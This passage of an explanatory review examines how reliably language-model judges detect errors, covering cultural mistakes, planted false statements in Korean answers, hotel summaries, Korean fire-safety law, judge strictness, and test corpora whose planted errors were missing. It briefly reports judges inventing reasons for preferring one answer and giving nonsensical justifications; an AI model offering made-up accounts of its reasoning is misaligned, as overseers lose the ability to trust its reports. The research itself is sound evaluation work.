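The judges' recall depended heavily on the kind of error. The ranges below cover the six judges with the best overall scores:

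| Kind of error | Example from the responses | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Language mistake | Using the Indonesian word for soybeans to mean soy milk | 36–72% |
| False fact about a country | Naming a degree that an Indonesian university doesn't offer | 38–69% |
| Wrong scope | Saying that Indonesia requires modest dress only at religious sites | 28–47% |
| Wrong connotation | Treating the scent of jasmine as a sign of peace, when many Indonesians associate it with death and spirits | 25–55% |
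| Missing context | Listing Indonesia's minority religions without Catholicism or Confucianism | 19–31% |

Judges were best at finding errors that can be checked in a dictionary or an encyclopedia. The other kinds, which depend more on interpretation, made up 46.5% of the errors that people found, compared with 39.1% of Gemini 3 Pro's and 24.0% of GPT-5.1's. These shares are approximate because Gemini 3.1 Pro categorized most of the errors, and its labels matched people's only moderately (a kappa of 0.56), though people agreed with one another only about as well (0.59).

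Many of these errors are details that would feel wrong to a local reader but aren't false. One story put a character in Bangladesh in a coffee shop. Bangladesh has coffee shops, but a local reader would expect a roadside tea stall. Overall recall is low partly because the definition of error is so broad. On false facts about a country, the best judge's recall is 69%, close to GPT-5's on the medical answers.

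Gemini 3.1 Pro had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.62 on Bengali responses about Bangladesh but only 0.30 on responses about the United States, so unfamiliarity with distant countries doesn't explain the results either. The Bengali responses contained many language mistakes that are easy to catch. About 70% of the errors that Americans marked were matters of interpretation, and Americans confirmed only 64% of one another's marks, the lowest rate in the study. Many Americans may dispute some of the errors that judges missed in the responses about the United States.

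Checking claims against outside sources didn't help much. In a separate test, the researchers had a model extract 15,134 claims about the four countries from the responses and check them against Wikipedia or Google Search results. Treating every unsupported claim as an error gave a recall of 24% with Wikipedia and 9% with Google, and a precision of 20% or less with either.

A passage can mislead even when every fact in it is correct. For example, one response described funerals using the Korean concept of *han*, a collective feeling of grief and sorrow. The search confirmed that *han* is a Korean concept with that meaning, but Korean annotators objected that the response made it seem specific to mourning the dead, when it is much broader.

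### False statements in Korean answers

*LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model* (Son, Ko and colleagues, 2024) tested factual errors more directly. An annotator inserted false information into 88 Korean answers that people had rated highly. Three reviewers then checked the altered passages, and the researchers kept the 54 answers whose errors all three recognized.

GPT-4o chose the original answer over the altered one in 36 of the 54 pairs (67%), and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so in 37 (69%). Both judges did much better on ordinary pairs of Korean answers where people had scored one clearly higher, choosing that answer 88% and 89% of the time. They could evidently tell a good Korean answer from a bad one, but they were less reliable when the only difference was a false statement.

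The judges did even worse without the original for comparison, each identifying the error in only 9 of the 54 altered answers. Small changes were the hardest to find. In the 34 answers where the annotator had changed only individual words, GPT-4o found one error and Claude found none. In the seven answers with a rewritten paragraph, GPT-4o found four and Claude found six.

When the judges saw both answers, these counts rose to 26 for GPT-4o and 32 for Claude. Since the two answers were nearly identical, any difference between them pointed to the error. A judge comparing two chatbots seldom gets this help, because their answers usually differ in almost every sentence.

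The judges may also have failed to act on some errors they noticed. If they had chosen the original whenever they identified the error and guessed in the remaining pairs, GPT-4o would have been right in about 74% of pairs and Claude in about 80%. Both scored lower. With only 54 pairs, unlucky guesses could explain the difference, but the judges also invented reasons for preferring one answer, GPT-4o in 13 cases and Claude in 16.

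Son and colleagues compared 20 models' ratings of ordinary Korean answers with people's ratings. After they controlled for model size, skill at judging English answers was a much better predictor of agreement with people than scores on Korean-language tests. General judging skill seems to carry over between languages, so poor Korean is probably not the main problem. But a judge also needs to know local facts to notice a changed name or date.

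The test can't show that Korean readers would have done better than the judges, because reviewers saw which passages the annotator had altered, while the judges had to find them. The test also kept only errors that every reviewer recognized, which favored people. Both judges date from 2024, so newer ones may find more.

### Hotel advertisements

Open-ended writing presents another difficulty, because a judge must separate false statements from acceptable exaggeration. Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood (2025), in *Real-World Summarization*, studied the short "highlights" that a language model writes from hotel descriptions. They count a mention of a view the hotel doesn't have as a source inconsistency, but they accept a phrase such as "a local gem" even if nothing in the description supports it.

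The researchers hired 124 crowd annotators through Prolific to mark errors in 496 highlights, with two annotators per highlight. They split the highlights into two sets, one with shorter descriptions and one with longer descriptions. On each set, one group of annotators made between 144 and 176 marks. GPT-4o made 298 marks on the set with shorter descriptions and 258 on the other, and often gave nonsensical reasons. It was especially prone to marking highlights as contradicting the description.

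Other judges marked too few errors. OpenAI's o3-mini marked very few, but the ones it marked were accurate. Google's Gemma 3 marked 85 and 93, and overlooked many details that the description didn't mention. Explicit instructions did not reliably correct the models' marking. When Schmidtová and colleagues asked the models to be more lenient and showed them a correct highlight, the models marked more errors.

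The crowd's error marks are a poor standard for scoring any of these judges. Only 24% of the annotators passed the attention checks. One check was a false claim that a hotel in Dubai had a view across the Hudson River, which both o3-mini and Gemma 3 caught. When company experts reviewed 60 of the crowd's marks, they found no error in 32. Schmidtová and colleagues suspect that annotators marked statements as errors when they couldn't quickly find the supporting passage in a long description.

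GPT-4o's extra marks alone are therefore weak evidence of false alarms, since a careful judge would also disagree with this crowd. The nonsensical reasons are better evidence that many of its marks were wrong. But Schmidtová and colleagues don't report how many of the marks were right, so the study doesn't show whether GPT-4o found more real errors than people did.

On a separate set of 120 highlights, a simple count of the words that a highlight shared with its description had a correlation of 0.63 with the share of annotators who saw no invented information. This suggests that many invented details bring in words that the source never uses, and that the count can catch some of them. It can't replace reading, because it can't detect that "no pool" contradicts "pool".

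### Questions about local law

Legal questions can have a definite answer and still be hard to check. In South Korean fire-safety law, a general act often leaves details to a decree, which may refer to another document. *Beyond Case Law* (Chae, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) describes a question about whether an open corridor counts towards the floor area used to classify a floor as "windowless". The fire-safety decree defines a windowless floor but takes its method of measuring area from a separate building decree, so someone who reads only the fire-safety decree cannot tell whether an answer is right.

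Chae and colleagues collected 876 questions that South Korea's National Fire Agency had answered, and tested whether search methods could find the relevant provisions. The best method placed about 55% of those provisions among its first ten results. Ordinary web search also often ranks an outdated fire code above the rules that replaced it in 2022.

They also gave five language models questions that required two linked provisions, but withheld one of them. The correct response was to say the information was insufficient. GPT-4o did so 72% of the time, and the other four models did so between 43% and 54% of the time. Further training on legal texts made two of the models better at answering when they had both provisions but worse at recognizing when one was missing.

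These models answered questions rather than judging answers, so the results don't measure how many legal errors a judge would miss. But a judge with the same gaps in its information might confidently reject a correct answer because it had found only part of the rule.

### Strictness and detection

A judge may flag more errors because it is better at finding them or because it has a lower threshold for calling something an error. GPT-4o seems to have had a lower threshold with the hotel highlights.

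*Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello, 2026) compared three judges on the same 11,943 claims. Gemini 2.5 Pro had made these claims in answer to medical, economic and general questions, citing a YouTube video as evidence for each. The judges decided whether the video's transcript, title and description supported the claim.

GPT-5.2 rejected two to three times as many claims as Gemini 3 Flash or Grok 4.1 Fast. On general questions, it rejected 18.7%, compared with about 6% for each of the others. GPT-5.2 mostly objected that claims overstated what the video said. Without objections of that kind, GPT-5.2 would have rejected 7.4% of the general claims, Gemini 3 Flash 5.6% and Grok 4.1 Fast 5.8%. The judges largely agreed on how often the system added unsupported details or contradicted the video, and differed mainly on how much exaggeration to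 allow.

Two annotators also labelled some of the claims, and one considered 46 out of 101 unsupported. GPT-5.2, the stricter judge, caught 45 of these, and Gemini caught all 46. Grok had rejected about as many claims as Gemini in the full set, but it missed seven of the 46. The comparison favors Gemini because Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello had used its verdicts to choose the sample. Even so, it suggests that judges with similar rejection rates can differ in how many errors they find.

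The other annotator labelled 102 claims, accepting 12 that GPT-5.2 had rejected and rejecting about six that it had accepted. Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello interpret the 12 as borderline claims that the annotator was willing to accept. That is plausible, but without a second check, they could also be exaggerations that the annotator missed.

Some false alarms come from missing evidence rather than strictness. For example, a transcript omits a figure that a video shows on screen but nobody reads aloud. When Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello let Gemini 3 Flash watch the videos for about 1,000 claims, the share counted as supported rose from 50% on the written evidence to about 63%. Roughly a quarter of the rejected claims therefore had support that was missing from the text.

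*JuICE* shows that recall alone can be misleading. In one test, the ten judges read single sentences and said whether each contained an error. Qwen3-30B, a small open model, had the highest average recall, at 64%, but its precision was only 24%. The published figures imply that it flagged roughly half of all sentences. Flagging half at random would find half of the errors with a precision of about 18%, so Qwen did only slightly better than chance.

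Accuracy can likewise overstate how well a lenient judge finds errors. Claude Opus 4.7 classified 85% of the sentences correctly but found only 24% of the faulty ones. By the same calculation, about 82% of the sentences had no confirmed error, so a judge that never flagged anything would have been right almost as often.

More detailed instructions can trade precision for recall without making a judge better overall. The researchers gave Gemini 3.1 Pro definitions of the kinds of cultural error, examples of them, or both. On average, its recall rose by about 5 percentage points and its precision fell by about 4, leaving its F1 score slightly lower. Recall rose most for cultural errors that require interpretation, so a developer who cares most about those might still accept the extra false alarms.

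The downside of strictness depends on how the verdicts are used. If a person reviews every flag, a strict judge adds some reading but may catch a dangerous mistake. If the verdicts train a chatbot automatically, nobody removes the false alarms, and a judge that treats every bold statement as an exaggeration could make the chatbot vague. A strict judge that compares two answers may also favor the one that makes fewer claims.

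### Are planted errors always errors?

Planted errors avoid disputes about human labels only if the errors are really there. Researchers often ask a language model to write the wrong answers, but the model doesn't always include an error.

In *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora*, Ballı (2026) describes a test he built from Turkish Wikipedia passages. DeepSeek wrote one faithful and one contradictory answer about each passage, and three judges then chose the answer they considered more faithful. One judge, GLM-5.2, was right 64% of the time in Turkish, compared with 96% on an existing English test.

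Ballı first thought that GLM was bad at judging Turkish. The same result appeared with 50 items and with 500. When Gemini wrote the answers instead of DeepSeek, GLM was right every time, which seemed to show that GLM had particular trouble with DeepSeek's errors.

Ballı then read the answers. His program had limited DeepSeek to five tokens (short pieces of text), which is enough for a judge to answer "A" or "B" but too few to write a false statement. About 81% of the supposedly wrong answers were the beginnings of conversational phrases such as "Of course". Another 12% were exact copies of the faithful answer, and the rest were other fragments. After Ballı raised the limit, nearly all of DeepSeek's wrong answers were usable, and GLM chose the faithful answer every time.

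The fault affected each measurement differently. GLM's apparent weakness in Turkish disappeared. The judges' preference for or against answers formatted with a bullet point was real, but its strength depended on the length of the answers, and DeepSeek's preference reversed. More data wouldn't have exposed either problem, because the additional items would have had the same fault.

A simple calculation shows how missing errors distort a detection score. Suppose a share v of the pairs contains no error, and the judge guesses on those pairs. If it chooses the correct answer with probability p on the valid pairs, its measured score is

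p_measured = (1 − v)·p + v·0.5.

A judge that is right on 90% of valid pairs would score 78% if 30% of the pairs had no error. The earlier estimate of detection, d = 2p − 1, shrinks in proportion to the share of invalid pairs, so here it falls by 30%, from 80% to 56%.

Son and colleagues avoided some of this distortion by discarding the 34 altered answers in which their reviewers could not identify the error. If they had kept those answers and GPT-4o had guessed on them, its score would have fallen from 67% to about 60%. Discarding the answers makes the reference more certain, but it also makes the test easier and may have removed real errors that the reviewers didn't know about.

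Faulty test material can also inflate a judge's score, so high scores on planted errors need as much scrutiny as low ones. Gemini chose the faithful answer in 99% of Ballı's original Turkish pairs, although none of the alternatives was a proper false answer. It could reject broken fragments without checking any facts, and when the two answers were identical, its score depended only on which position it preferred.

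One safeguard is to create errors with a fixed rule, such as replacing the first number in a sentence. Ballı tried this on 50 sentences and deliberately had the program skip 20 of them. A simple comparison with the original text found all 20 unchanged sentences. But the comparison can't show that a changed sentence is false, and a rule produces only the kinds of error its author thought of, so a rule for swapping numbers would not produce the jasmine mistake.

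For answers written by a language model, Ballı recommends reading 15 to 20 from each model, language and prompt before calculating any results. If a share f of the answers is faulty, the number n that someone must read at random to have a 99% chance of seeing at least one faulty answer is

n = ln(0.01) / ln(1 − f), rounded up.

To have a 99% chance of seeing at least one faulty answer, a reader needs to check 13 answers if 30% are faulty, 44 if 10% are and 90 if 5% are. Reading 20 would reveal a widespread fault like Ballı's but could easily miss an occasional one. The reader also needs to know the subject. Anyone can see that an answer stops after two words, but a reader needs some knowledge of Korea to notice that a supposedly false statement about a Korean custom is true.
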